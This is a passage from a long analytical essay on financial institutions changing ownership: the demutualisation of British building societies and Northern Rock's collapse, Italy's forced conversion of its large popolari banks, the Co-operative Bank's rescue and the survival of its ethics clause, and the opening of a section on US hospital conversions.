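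Conversion did not bring faster growth either, which is the other purpose of capital. Converted societies' assets grew by a median of 12.1% a year in the first three years, and the matched mutuals' by 13.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some boards may have wanted the ability to issue shares more than the money itself, as Prudential seems to have done in America. But mutuals could raise money too. Several, including Nationwide, sold subordinated debt or permanent interest-bearing shares, which pay a fixed return, and Nationwide later added deferred shares. The remaining societies held 25% of British mortgages by 1999. The Building Societies Association's *Fair pricing in financial services* (2019) put their share at 23% twenty years later, so they had roughly kept pace with a growing market.

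Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, used case studies of every converted society and rejected the idea that mutuality had become obsolete. He found that changes in the industry made conversion necessary only where a larger company took over a small society. In the other cases he identified four motives: keeping full independence as an organization, keeping operational independence, growing by acquisition, and a revolt by members.

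The law protected newly converted companies from takeover for five years. Cook and colleagues suggest that medium-sized societies such as Northern Rock and Alliance & Leicester may have converted partly to stay independent. The acquisition motive fits Abbey National and Halifax, which each went on to buy a smaller society.

### Who gained from the vote

Mike Blackburn of Halifax said that most of the arguments for conversion meant little to members, and that "the single argument that will convince them is the release-of-value argument." That argument worked at Woolwich, where about 2.6 million members would receive free shares worth at least £850 each, according to The Independent's *Conversion of Woolwich wins 95% backing*. Many of those at the meeting applauded speeches against the plan, but proxy votes had already settled the result.

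According to Dayson's sociology thesis, *Carpetbaggers and Credit Unions* (2002), British demutualizations distributed £35 billion in 1997, more than the £22 billion that privatization raised during Margaret Thatcher's eleven years as prime minister. A person who had put £100 into the right society before the cut-off date could expect to receive between £800 and £2,500. Thousands of people joined societies to get these payouts, and the press called them carpetbaggers.

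Boards led the early conversions. But in April 1999, Bradford & Bingley members seeking a windfall forced a vote on conversion against the directors' advice. They won 62% of the overall vote, although 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual. The result fell short of the statutory threshold and was not binding, but the board then decided to convert. Campaigners had talked of an average payout of £2,000, but the average member received 250 shares, worth £610 at the end of the first day's trading.

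Directors stood to gain from conversion. When Lloyds agreed to buy Cheltenham & Gloucester, the chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary. A campaigner against conversion reported that one Bradford & Bingley director's pay rose from £87,698 in 1999 to £221,530 in 2000. *Conversion, performance and executive compensation in UK building societies* (Shiwakoti, Ashton and Keasey, 2004) found that company performance did not justify such increases across the converted societies, and concluded that the prospect of higher pay may have helped to drive the conversions. Pay would also have risen sharply if the new banks had simply matched what other banks paid, so the finding makes this motive plausible but does not prove it.

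### Rates, costs and funding after conversion

Members got a single payment when their society converted, but afterwards savers earned permanently less and borrowers paid permanently more. Heffernan (2005) found this in *The effect of UK building society conversion on pricing behaviour*, which compared monthly interest rates at converted and remaining societies from 1995 to 2001. The new banks also changed their rates faster when market rates moved, and a larger share of their products were what Heffernan calls "rip-offs".

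The Kent data give a rough idea of the size of the difference. A lender's net interest margin is the interest it earns less the interest it pays, as a share of its interest-earning assets. Margins fell everywhere in the 1990s as interest rates came down, but they fell less at the converted societies.

| Median | Converted, 3 years before | Converted, 3 years after | Matched mutuals, 3 years before | Matched mutuals, 3 years after |
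|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net interest margin (%) | 3.28 | 2.00 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| Return on equity (%) | 22.4 | 26.0 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Operating costs per £100 of assets | £1.35 | £1.35 | £1.36 | £1.00 |
| Retail share of funding (%) | 74.8 | 69.0 | 78.9 | 77.0 |
| Home loans as share of lending (%) | 93.6 | 91.2 | 95.2 | 97.7 |

The gap in margins widened from 0.24 percentage points to 0.67, so conversion was associated with an increase of about 0.43 points. If borrowers bore all of it, someone with a £50,000 mortgage paid about £215 more a year, which exceeded a £1,000 windfall in under five years. Cook and colleagues report a similar estimate from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, that a typical borrower was worse off after four years. A carpetbagger with £100 in a savings account was clearly better off. Many of those who paid the higher rates were later customers who had received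 no windfall.

Part of this gap may come from the mutuals. *Base rate pass through*, a Bank of England paper, points out that surviving societies had reason to offer unusually good rates to prove the value of mutuality. They paid for these rates out of profit, and KPMG found that their average capital ratio slipped from 8.4% to 8.29%. But a 1997 study by the investment bank SBC Warburg Dillon Read estimated that four of the largest societies could keep up such pricing indefinitely and the rest for between nine and thirty-four years. In the first half of 2019, societies still paid more on instant-access savings, at 0.92% against an average of 0.50% across deposit-takers, according to the Building Societies Association's *Savers £450 million better off with building societies*.

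Supporters of conversion also promised efficiency. At the time of a 2006 parliamentary inquiry, the mortgage trade magazine MPA quoted a Northern Rock spokesperson: "It is clear that mutual status does not encourage efficiency." Measured against assets, however, the converted societies' costs did not fall after conversion, while the mutuals cut theirs by about a quarter. The converted societies did look more efficient on the common ratio of costs to income, which in the three years after conversion was 48% for the typical converted society and 60% for the typical mutual. But that ratio falls whenever a lender widens its margin, even if it saves nothing. Shiwakoti and colleagues found no significant gain in efficiency from conversion in regressions that allowed for size and type of business.

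Risk changed too. Before conversion, the societies that converted and those that stayed mutual set aside similar amounts for bad debts. Over the five years afterwards, the converted societies set aside 0.14% of their loans each year, compared with 0.06% for the mutuals. Four of the ten converted societies had become part of other banks by then, so the 0.14% figure probably reflects mainly the six that floated.

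### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, based in Newcastle, became a bank on 1 October 1997, which freed it from the rule that building societies could raise no more than half their funds from wholesale markets. Klimecki and Willmott (2009), in *From demutualisation to meltdown*, trace its collapse, and Bradford & Bingley's, to the increased wholesale borrowing, new kinds of investors and unrestricted securitization that conversion allowed. In a securitization, a lender packages mortgages into bonds, sells them and uses the money to make more loans. Northern Rock could therefore grow much faster than its savings accounts did.

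By 2006 Northern Rock's loans were 321% of its deposits. No building society could lawfully have reached that figure, because members' savings must supply at least half of a society's funds. Each £100 of savings can therefore support about £200 of loans, plus a little more from the society's own capital.

Northern Rock's model depended on investors continuing to lend. In August 2007 banks lost confidence in one another and wholesale lending dried up. Depositors heard that the bank was in trouble, and in September they queued outside its branches to withdraw their money, as Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed* recounts. The withdrawals pushed the bank's ratio of loans to deposits above 850% that year. The government took it into public ownership on 22 February 2008.

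In January 2010 the government split Northern Rock in two. Northern Rock plc took the savings accounts and new lending, and Virgin Money completed its purchase of that company on 1 January 2012. A second company kept most of the old mortgages. It joined Bradford & Bingley's nationalized loans in a state-owned body that aimed to repay taxpayers about £50 billion. In 2019 that body sold the Northern Rock loans to the American bank Citi.

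CYBG, the owner of Clydesdale Bank, bought Virgin Money in 2018 and took its name. In 2024 Nationwide offered £2.9 billion for the combined bank. City AM reported in *Virgin Money shareholders approve £2.9bn Nationwide takeover despite analyst warnings* that 89% of the votes cast were in favor. The takeover returned what remained of Northern Rock's savings business to a building society after 27 years.

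Other converted societies also shifted away from retail savings, but Northern Rock went much further. Shiwakoti and colleagues put the average ratio of loans to deposits just before the crisis at 400% for converted societies, 126% for mutuals and 115% for banks. Few converted societies were still independent by then, so Northern Rock must have raised their average considerably.

### Which protections held

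The shelter from takeover protected the new companies' boards, and it protected them only in part. The Building Societies Act 1997 barred anyone from holding more than 15% of a newly floated society's shares until five years after the conversion. The limit ended early in any of three ways:

- the company bought a financial institution;
- holders of 75% of all its shares voted to lift the limit;
- the Bank of England lifted it in depositors' interests.

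Woolwich's sale shows that the limit could do little to prevent a takeover once a board wanted to sell. Barclays made its bid in August 2000, three years after Woolwich floated. The terms in Woolwich's *Offer by Barclays PLC* (2000) required the 15% limit to lapse and included a shareholder vote on buying the rest of Sedgwick Independent Financial Consultants, a small financial adviser in which Woolwich already held shares. Woolwich announced that October that holders of 599 million shares had backed the purchase. That was 98% of the votes cast but only 39% of the 1,521 million shares in issue, well below the 75% needed to lift the limit directly. Buying the adviser was probably the way to remove the limit without reaching that threshold. Barclays completed the takeover that month.

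The voting thresholds did not prevent conversions either. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that the law in effect requires more votes to sell a society to an existing company than to float it. Four societies still sold themselves to existing companies, because thresholds are easy to meet when every voter is paid. *MPs urge change in conversion law* (The Independent, 1999) reports that the Treasury Committee wanted to give borrowers equal weight with savers and limit windfalls to people who had been members for two years, which is roughly what Parliament had tried to do in 1986.

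The societies found a better defense themselves. Since November 1997 Nationwide has required new members to assign any windfall from a conversion to charity, and many other societies adopted the same rule. Members who joined before the rule can still gain a windfall by voting to convert, but those who joined afterwards would get nothing except, on Heffernan's evidence, a worse interest rate. Members remain free to convert, but the newer ones no longer have the only incentive that Blackburn thought would persuade them. The rule also becomes more effective as new members replace old ones, whereas the takeover shelter had an expiry date.

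Charitable assignment does not fully explain why the conversions stopped. Nationwide's members rejected conversion in 1998, when nearly all of them had joined before the rule and would still have received a windfall. In 2001 the directors refused to hold another vote. By then Parliament had raised the turnout needed among savers to 50% and let societies demand more signatures before members could put a resolution on the agenda. Shiwakoti and colleagues credit charitable assignment with helping to end the conversions, but add that most of the remaining societies were too small to float. Still, no society has floated since 2000, and charitable assignment is the only protection discussed here that reduced members' motive to convert. It does not restrain a board that wants better pay or a bigger company, though such a board would have much less to offer its members.

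### Societies that failed without converting

Barclays bought Woolwich, and Santander bought Abbey National, years before the crisis, while both former building societies were sound. Co-op News, a publication of the cooperative movement, therefore goes too far in calling demutualization "an undoubted failure" on the grounds that all the new mortgage banks failed. Gosling's *MPs first draft of banking crisis history*, also written for the cooperative press, traces three of the four banks that the government rescued to former building societies: Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley, and Lloyds through its purchase of HBOS. The Lloyds link is doubtful, since the heaviest losses at HBOS came from corporate lending, which was mainly the old Bank of Scotland's business. The fourth bank, Royal Bank of Scotland, had never been a mutual.

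A better argument for mutuality is that the remaining societies took less risk than the law allowed. They could have raised half their funds from wholesale markets, but in the first five years after the societies they were matched with converted, the median mutual still raised 75% of its funds from retail savers. The legal cap alone cannot explain that. Managers without shares or options had less to gain from a risk that paid off and could lose their jobs if it failed.

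Some remaining societies got into trouble anyway. Nationwide absorbed the Cheshire, Derbyshire and Dunfermline societies during the crisis. The authorities had to break up Dunfermline after it lost money on commercial property, since a cap on wholesale funding does not stop a lender from making bad loans. Of the ten large mutuals in the Kent study, four had given up their independence by the end of 2010. Portman joined Nationwide in 2007, before the crisis, and Derbyshire joined it later. Britannia merged with the Co-operative Bank, and Chelsea joined Yorkshire.

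Mergers have long hidden failures among building societies. Between 1981 and 1993, 115 of 200 societies merged into others, and those that reported a loss were much more likely to do so. Counting only collapses therefore makes mutuals look stronger than they were, because a stronger society usually took over a weak one before it collapsed. Customers still fared differently in a merger than in a collapse. Savers at Derbyshire became members of Nationwide, while savers at Bradford & Bingley became customers of Santander, and the state took over the mortgages.

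## Cooperative banks in Italy and Britain

Most of the British building societies that converted were healthy and chose to, but Italy's largest cooperative banks and Britain's Co-operative Bank had much less choice. In 2015 the Italian government ordered ten banks to give up their cooperative form, because supervisors wanted them to be able to raise capital quickly. In Britain, losses left the Co-operative Bank £1.5 billion short of capital in 2013, and its creditors took over most of its shares.

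### The Italian decree

Italy has two kinds of cooperative bank. Credit cooperatives lend mainly to their members within a limited area and cannot normally convert. The *banche popolari*, or "people's banks", date from the nineteenth century. *The value of voting rights in Italian cooperative banks* (Botta and Colombo, 2020) describes them as governed like cooperatives but doing business like commercial banks. Each member had one vote, the rules limited how much anyone could own, and the board could reject applicants for membership. But a popolare could lend to anyone, open branches anywhere, pay out its profits and list its shares on the stock market. Rejected applicants could still own shares and collect dividends, but they could not vote.

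Outsiders could therefore invest in a popolare, but they could not buy influence over it. That rule was the only important difference left between the big popolari and other banks. Rossi (2015), the director general of the Bank of Italy, listed 37 popolari in his testimony to parliament, *Audizione nell’ambito dell’istruttoria legislativa sul disegno di legge C. 2844*. The ten largest held €530 billion, or 91% of the group's assets. They had branches in 60 provinces on average, against about 70 for Italy's three biggest banks.

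On 20 January 2015, Matteo Renzi's government approved a decree requiring popolari with more than €8 billion of assets to become joint-stock companies, shrink below the limit or wind themselves up. They had 18 months to do so after the Bank of Italy issued the detailed rules. The smallest bank above the limit had €12.5 billion of assets, and the largest below it had €6.2 billion. Parliament converted the decree into law in March. FIRSTonline, an Italian business news site that welcomed the reform, reported that the Senate passed it by 155 votes to 92, and that the banks' lobby had blocked every earlier attempt over twenty years.

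### Why the government acted

"We have too many bankers and we deliver too little credit," Renzi said that day, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2015). Italian banks had done worst in the European health check of late 2014, and lending to businesses had been shrinking for three years. Aloisi and Za (2015) report in *Shock therapy to spur wave of mergers among Italy's 'popolari' banks* that the government expected conversion to strengthen the banks and eventually support lending.

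The supervisors' main concern was capital. Rossi argued that after the financial crisis a bank had to be able to raise a lot of money fast. Under new European rules, a bank that failed to do so could go into resolution, in which the authorities take charge and make shareholders and some creditors bear the losses. Only large investors could supply the money in time, and they would want a say in how the bank used it, but a popolare could offer each of them only one vote.

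The capital figures alone do not make a strong case. In September 2014 the large popolari had top-quality capital equal to 11.6% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with 11.7% at Italy's six other large banks. Almost all the popolari in the health check had raised capital or taken similar steps in 2013 and 2014 to pass, while they were still cooperatives. Rossi complained that they had acted late and only after the Bank of Italy insisted. Because the official results used figures from the end of 2013, the press treated seven of the eight popolari in the health check as not having fully passed.

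His figures on loans are more persuasive. Borrowers were in difficulty on 18.7% of the large popolari's loans, two percentage points more than the Italian average. The banks had set aside only 32% of those loans to cover losses, ten points less than average. A bank that has set aside too little will probably lose more later, so its capital ratio looks better than it should. The popolari also had little profit to absorb such losses, with a return on equity of 2%.

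Rossi's second reason was bad management. Just over one in ten members took part in the large popolari's 2014 meetings, counting proxies. That was a much higher turnout than the three voters per thousand at New York's mutual life insurers, but Rossi thought it did harm, because directors had to campaign for several thousand votes and were tempted to hand out favors. Botta and Colombo cite testimony from the head of Consob, the Italian markets regulator, that staff unions coordinated their votes and in effect controlled some of the banks. Deminor, a firm that advises investors, notes in *Italy’s reform of mutual banks* that shareholders of Banca Popolare di Milano had already rejected a voluntary reform.

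Some critics proposed keeping the cooperative form and giving large investors board seats in proportion to their capital. Rossi replied that this would not raise enough money. Yet the same decree let the smaller popolari issue securities that could carry the right to appoint some of the directors, so the government thought this kind of compromise could work for a small bank. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, Parliament's only concession on conversion was a temporary 5% cap on votes to slow takeovers.

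Supervisors also denied that conversion would destroy anything cooperative. Barbagallo (2016), a Bank of Italy official, said the popolari had kept the cooperative legal form and voting rule while moving steadily away from their mutual origins. The Bank of Italy had wanted the reform for years, so its officials were not neutral, but research is consistent with their view. In a 2015 study that Botta and Colombo summarize, European cooperative banks had better-quality loans than joint-stock banks before and during the crisis, and somewhat lower costs. Large, loosely organized cooperatives such as the biggest popolari did not have the cost advantage.

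### Six years in court

In May 2015 the Lombardy region, home to several of the banks, asked Italy's constitutional court to strike down the decree, without success. Shareholders of Banca Popolare di Sondrio, and later of Banca Popolare di Bari, brought a more serious challenge.

They objected to losing their votes and to a rule on refunds. A member who opposes a conversion can normally leave and have the company buy back their shares. At a bank, these refunds take out capital just when the conversion is supposed to bring it in. The decree therefore let the Bank of Italy limit or delay refunds, so members could lose their votes and also be unable to get their money back.

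Late in 2016 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, suspended the Bank of Italy's rules on refunds and referred the case to the constitutional court, the Bergamo newspaper La Rassegna reported. On 15 May 2018 the constitutional court rejected all the objections. It accepted the limits on refunds as a way of meeting capital requirements, according to the administrative courts' summary, Giustizia Amministrativa's *Corte costituzionale, sentenza 15 maggio 2018, n. 99* (2018).

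The Council of State then referred the case to the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Adusbef and Others* on 16 July 2020. The judges found that the Italian rules could discourage foreign investors and so restricted the free movement of capital. EU law generally forbids such restrictions unless a country can justify them, and the judges left the Council of State to decide whether Italy had done so. Both sides claimed to have won. The popolari's trade association told FIRSTonline that the court had confirmed what the association had always said, while the legal scholar Masci, in *Anche la Corte di giustizia, dopo la Corte costituzionale, “salva” la riforma*, read the judgment as saving the reform. The reform did survive, as the Council of State dismissed the remaining appeals in 2021. Sondrio converted that December, nearly seven years after the decree.

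A capital markets law later doubled the assets a popolare can hold while remaining a cooperative, according to Locci's *Contributo allo studio delle banche popolari*. The two smallest of the ten banks would have been under the new limit of €16 billion on their 2014 figures.

### What became of the ten banks

The asset figures are Rossi's, for June 2014.

| Bank | Assets (€ billion) | Joint-stock company from | Later fate |
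|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Popolare | 126.0 | 2016 | Merged into Banco BPM, January 2017 |
| UBI | 123.2 | 2015 | Bought by Intesa Sanpaolo, 2020 |
| Popolare dell'Emilia Romagna (BPER) | 60.9 | 2016 | Independent at the end of 2025 |
| Popolare di Milano | 48.8 | 2016 | Merged into Banco BPM, January 2017 |
| Popolare di Vicenza | 46.1 | 2016 | Failed, June 2017; sound part sold to Intesa |
| Veneto Banca | 37.9 | 2015 | Failed, June 2017; sound part sold to Intesa |
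| Popolare di Sondrio | 33.0 | 2021 | Taken over by BPER, 2025 |
| Credito Valtellinese | 26.9 | 2016 | Bought by the French cooperative group Crédit Agricole, 2021 |
| Popolare di Bari | 14.9 | 2020 | Rescued by a state-owned bank, 2020 |
| Popolare dell'Etruria | 12.5 | Did not convert | Broken up, November 2015; sound part sold to UBI, 2017 |

By the end of 2025 only BPER and Banco BPM were still independent. The government had hoped for fewer, larger banks, and this was roughly the result.

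The result for capital was worse, as four of the ten banks failed or needed rescuing. Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca converted as the law required, but Botta and Colombo report that they still could not raise enough capital after losses had wiped out what they had. Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's two largest banks, paid a symbolic €0.50 for the sound part of each. Conversion gives investors votes, but these are worth very little in a bank whose losses are unknown. Neither bank had listed its shares. Both had sold them directly to buyers and arranged resales themselves, so the shareholders who lost money had invested at prices no market had tested. Consob later criticized this practice because it did not ensure fair prices.

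Conversion might have helped these two if it had come ten years earlier, when they could still have attracted investors. The stronger popolari had raised capital without converting. The evidence that the voting rule kept out necessary capital is therefore limited to a middle group of banks that were too weak to rely on their members but sound enough to attract outsiders.

### Share prices and lending

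Investors evidently thought the voting rule had been costing them money. Botta and Colombo measured how much the seven listed popolari rose beyond what general market movements would predict, from two trading days before the decree, when rumors began, to one day after it. The average rise was 19%, or 14% without Popolare dell'Etruria, which rose 47% and had its shares suspended three weeks later. A comparison group of eight listed joint-stock banks gained 2.4%, so the reform was probably worth about 12% to shareholders.

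The estimate is weaker over a longer period. When Botta and Colombo used a second statistical method and followed the shares for about a month, the effect was clear at only two of the seven banks. Banks with less capital gained more, which fits the argument that the voting rule kept capital out, though seven banks are too few to prove it. Smaller banks gained more too, which suggests that investors were also betting on takeovers. A higher share price does not show whether borrowers or savers were better off.

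The evidence on lending to small firms and on local credit is thin, and none of it tests the 2015 reform directly. *Bank lending to small firms* (Finaldi Russo, Nigro and Pastorelli, 2023) found that after Italy's two recessions, banks became more selective in lending to firms of every size except the largest. Larger banks and those with weaker finances did most of the tightening for the smallest firms. Several big popolari were both large and weak, so they might well have cut this lending even if they had remained cooperatives.

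A matched comparison like the Kent study of building societies is difficult here. The smallest bank the law covered was twice the size of the largest it exempted, and many of the ten covered banks failed or merged within a few years.

The closest careful study covers the other kind of Italian cooperative bank, the credit cooperatives. A 2016 law made them join a larger group run by a joint-stock parent company or give up their cooperative status. Many merged first. *All that Glitters is Not Gold!* (Cucinelli, Ielasi and Zambelli, 2024) compares credit cooperatives that merged with similar ones that did not, using data on 594 Italian banks from 2008 to 2020. The merged banks became less stable, and neither their capital nor their profits improved noticeably. The paper also cites a 2023 study that found the new groups achieved economies of scale. Credit cooperatives kept one member, one vote,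 so these results do not show what abolishing that rule did.

### The Co-operative Bank's rescue

The Co-operative Bank began in 1872 as a bank for Britain's cooperative movement, but it was never a cooperative. Save Our Bank's *Capital Raising at Co-operative Banks* (2017), a paper from a campaign group of the bank's customers, explains that it was a public limited company whose only shareholder was the Co-operative Group, a cooperative best known for its food shops. Customers had no vote in the bank unless they had joined the Group, and even then they voted only for the people who chose the Group's board.

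The Co-operative Bank grew by taking over Britannia Building Society in 2009, but it also took on a large book of commercial property loans that later went bad. It then agreed to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, which would have raised its market share from 1% to 7%, according to *Ethics, mutuals and the Co-operative Bank's unclear future* (Stubbs, 2013). The deal collapsed in April 2013, which led outsiders to question the bank's finances. In June the bank announced a £1.5 billion plan to repair its capital.

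The Co-operative Group could not sell shares in itself or afford the whole sum. After months of bargaining, the bank's lenders supplied most of the rest by giving up what it owed them. The law firm Weil sets out the terms in *The Co-operative Bank*. The Group's old shares became almost worthless, and it paid new money for about 30% of the new ones. Investors who held the bank's dated bonds, many of them hedge funds, exchanged them for about 70% of the shares and some new bonds. The exchange created capital because the bank no longer had to repay the old bonds. The prospectus warned investors that their bonds would probably become worthless if they refused.

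The Co-operative Bank's losses fell on its owner and its bondholders, whereas Northern Rock's had fallen on the state, and they continued after 2013. Reuters Events reported that the bank raised another £400 million, and that the Group's stake fell to 20% because the Group did not put in its full share. The bank put itself up for sale in February 2017, found no buyer and turned to its investors for a further rescue of about £700 million. The Group lost the rest of its stake in that restructuring, which took effect on 1 September 2017.

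### What the articles promised

The Co-operative Bank had published an Ethical Policy since 1992. The policy was based on polls of the bank's customers and listed the kinds of business it would not finance. Until 2013 the policy depended on the Group's goodwill. When the hedge funds arrived, the bank wrote cooperative values into its articles of association, the company's constitution, for the first time.

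According to Weil, the 2013 articles committed the bank to the "values of the co-operative movement" and to seeking recognition as a good corporate citizen. A Values and Ethics Committee made up mostly of independent directors was to set the ethical policies. Nobody could change these provisions without the Group's consent while the Group held at least 20% of the shares.

The Co-operative Bank's *Values and Ethics Report 2015* went further, describing the Ethical Policy itself as "written into" the articles. Customers had already disputed this in Save Our Bank's *Press Release* (2013), which objected that the articles did not mention the policy by name or require an outside audit.

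The Co-operative Bank's current *Articles of Association* (2025) support the customers' view. They begin by saying that nothing in them restricts what the company may do, then require the bank to run its business in a way informed by cooperative values, "to the extent practicable". Directors must have regard to the ethical policies that the board approves from time to time, and must consider the need to support social and environmental aims when they decide on dividends. The board appoints the ethics committee, the board's chair leads it, and it can only recommend policies. No article forbids lending to arms dealers, so the board could probably drop its policy against such loans without breaking the articles.

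The protection was also hard to enforce. The Group could veto other shareholders' changes to the clause, but it had no special power to make the board follow it, and customers never had any right to enforce it. That veto ended in 2017, when the Group's stake fell below 20%. The investors who owned the bank could then delete the clause with a three-quarters majority, which British company law requires for a change to the articles.

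Customers could only organize and threaten to leave. By February 2017, Save Our Bank had more than 10,000 supporters, and almost 1,500 had joined its Customer Union for Ethical Banking as paying members. That December the members voted to stay with the Co-operative Bank under its new owners, and in 2019 the bank formally recognized the union. The threat carried some weight because the bank marketed itself on its ethics. In its 2018 report, the bank said its cooperative brand depended on how it did business "rather than our ownership".

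### Lending exclusions under investor owners

The hedge funds kept the exclusions and let the bank add to them. The bank announced a revised policy in January 2015, after another customer poll. According to the newspaper report *Campaigners claim credit for boosting bank’s ethics*, the bank kept its refusals to finance arms dealers, abusers of labor rights, companies that tested cosmetics on animals and fossil fuel firms. It added tax avoiders, payday lenders and businesses that seriously damaged the habitats of endangered species. UNEP FI, the United Nations' partnership with banks and insurers, later described the bank as still refusing to serve fossil fuel producers.

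How far the bank kept to the policy is harder to check, because most of the evidence comes from the bank. For some years an outside firm reviewed its claims. The Co-operative Bank's *Values and Ethics Report 2014* and *Values and Ethics Report 2016* both carried assurance statements from DNV GL, a certification company. By 2020 these reviews had stopped, and Save Our Bank was calling on the bank to bring them back. They stopped under investor ownership, and nothing in the articles prevented this, as the campaigners had warned in 2013.

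The bank also hurt some of the customers the policy was meant to attract. In 2015 it closed the accounts of several civil society groups, which led Amnesty International to investigate. The Co-operative Bank (2017) replied that its communication with the groups had fallen short of its own standards. The policy's exclusions limited whom the bank would finance but gave nobody a right to an account.

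The exclusions probably cost the new owners little. As part of the rescue, the bank withdrew from most lending to large companies to concentrate on households and smaller firms, so it rarely had to turn away borrowers such as oil companies. The exclusions also attracted customers who could easily have banked elsewhere. The bank was less willing to keep things that cost more, such as branches. It had 164 branches at the end of 2015 and about 50 by 2023, though other British banks were closing branches too.

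### Back to a mutual owner

In 2020, Cerberus, an American investment firm, made an unsuccessful offer for the Co-op Bank. In December 2023 the bank announced exclusive talks with Coventry Building Society, the second-largest society in Britain. They agreed terms on 24 May 2024. Coventry would pay £780 million in cash, of which it could hold back up to £125 million for three years depending on the bank's results, according to Reuters' *Coventry Building Society to buy Co-op Bank for $990 mln*. Addleshaw Goddard (2024), the law firm that advised Coventry, said that owners of about 88% of one class of shares and all of the other had signed. Regulators approved the sale in November, and Coventry completed it on 1 January 2025, according to Tuahene (2025), in *Cov BS completes buyout of Co-op Bank*. The combined group had about £89 billion of assets.

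The three rescues had come to about £2.6 billion, more than three times what Coventry paid. The bank's owners as a group did not make money, although investors who bought in late may have.

Co-op News' *Coventry Building Society completes takeover of the Co-op Bank* welcomed the bank's return to mutual ownership, but the bank's customers did not gain a vote. The bank remains a separate company with its own licence, and an account there does not make someone a member of Coventry. Coventry's own members did not vote on the purchase either. The bank passed from a cooperative owner to investors and then to a mutual, and its customers never controlled it.

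The values clause survived all of this. The bank's owners amended its articles five times between 2018 and 2023, and Coventry amended them again on 7 February 2025, five weeks after it took over. Coventry Building Society's *Nomination and Governance Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) still make a committee responsible for recommending the bank's cooperative values and ethical policies. Coventry controls all the shares and could remove the clause at any time. For now it has less reason to do so than the hedge funds had, because it answers to savers and borrowers and has bought a brand built on the ethical policy.

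### Why one rule went and the other stayed

The one member, one vote rule greatly benefited the people it protected. Botta and Colombo estimate that removing it was worth about 12% of the banks' market value to the investors it had kept out. Supervisors thought the rule was a direct obstacle to the popolari raising new capital. No version of it could give large investors the influence they wanted, so parliament had to either keep it or abolish it. Members could not negotiate terms, and the courts only delayed abolition.

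The Co-operative Bank's values clause never stopped the bank from raising capital. Investors got the shares, votes and dividends, and had to accept some exclusions that the bank's customers liked. They could have removed the clause at any time after 2017 but seem to have seen no profit in doing so. Its survival is weak evidence that such clauses are strong, because nobody outside the bank could have made the owners keep it if it had become unprofitable.

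The Italian banks had no such promise. No rule required a popolare to lend locally, to small firms or to its own members, so any cooperative conduct depended on members' votes and on habit. Once members lost those votes, customers and courts had nothing to hold a bank to, and researchers had no written standard to measure it against.

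## What happened to patients when hospitals changed owners

Researchers know far more about how American hospitals treat patients than about how Italian banks treat small firms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over, records every hospital stay it pays for, and hospitals report their staffing and finances each year. Hundreds of hospitals have changed owners since the 1980s while similar ones have not, so researchers can match and compare the two groups using a much larger sample than the ten building societies provided.

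A nonprofit hospital can become a for-profit one. A city or county can hand its public hospital to a private operator. A private equity firm, which buys companies with its investors' money and a lot of debt and usually sells them within a few years, can buy a hospital of any kind. These changes overlap only partly. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) covers 258 American privatizations. A for-profit operator took over in only 28% of them, and a nonprofit took over in most. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) covers 66 private equity purchases. In 45 of them the hospital was already for-profit, so the purchase replaced one set of investors with another.

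### Why weak hospitals look for buyers

A hospital has to pay for buildings, scanners and computer systems years before patients' bills cover the cost. The average comparison hospital in a 2024 study summarized by BenefitsPRO (2024) had assets of about $96 million. Nonprofit hospitals raise much of the money for these purchases by selling bonds, which rating agencies grade by how likely the hospital is to repay them. A hospital that loses money gets a lower grade and pays more interest. On $50 million of debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs $500,000 a year, which lowers the profit margin of a hospital with $100 million of revenue by half a percentage point. A financially weak hospital may then put off replacing its equipment and lose doctors and patients to better-equipped neighbors.

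Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, write that many hospitals were already in financial distress when they converted, partly because demand for overnight stays had fallen. Some wanted to raise money from shareholders because other capital seemed more expensive, even though they could lose their tax exemption by converting. Public hospitals also wanted more freedom over staffing and to serve a wider area. The Commonwealth Fund's *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions on Hospitals* (2001) also found that poor finances predicted conversion between 1985 and 1996.

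Cutler and Horwitz (1998), in *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-profit to For-profit Status*, counted about 330 conversions in 25 years, or 7% of the country's 5,000 nonprofit hospitals. They examined two cases closely, Wesley Medical Center in Wichita and the Columbia/HealthOne system in Denver. Boards worried about servicing their debts and about future government payments, but their culture and their idea of the hospital's mission also mattered, because a board that already thinks of its hospital as a business has less to give up by selling it.

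### Nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published the best-known modern study of these conversions in the medical journal JAMA in 2014. They matched 237 hospitals that became for-profit with others of similar size and teaching status in the same region, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds* reports that there were 631 comparison hospitals, that the conversions took place between 2003 and 2010, and that the researchers compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after. The converting hospitals had 1.8 million Medicare patients and the others had 4.8 million, according to Healthcare Dive.

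Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the hospitals that converted and by 0.4 points at the others, so conversion seems to have added about 1.8 points. Relative to the comparison group, the converting hospitals showed no change in death rates, in how often they gave recommended treatments, in the number of Medicare patients they admitted, or in the share of those patients who were poor, disabled or from a minority. Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that for improving care, "focusing on things like for-profit or nonprofit status is a distraction."

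That conclusion goes further than the data. Joynt and colleagues measured poverty by the share of Medicare patients who also had Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. This measure leaves out patients without Medicare, including most uninsured people and most younger people on Medicaid. They also had no reliable measure of charity care and said they could not rule out a fall in it. Since a poor patient on Medicare still brings in Medicare's payment, a hospital looking for profit has more reason to avoid the patients the study left out.

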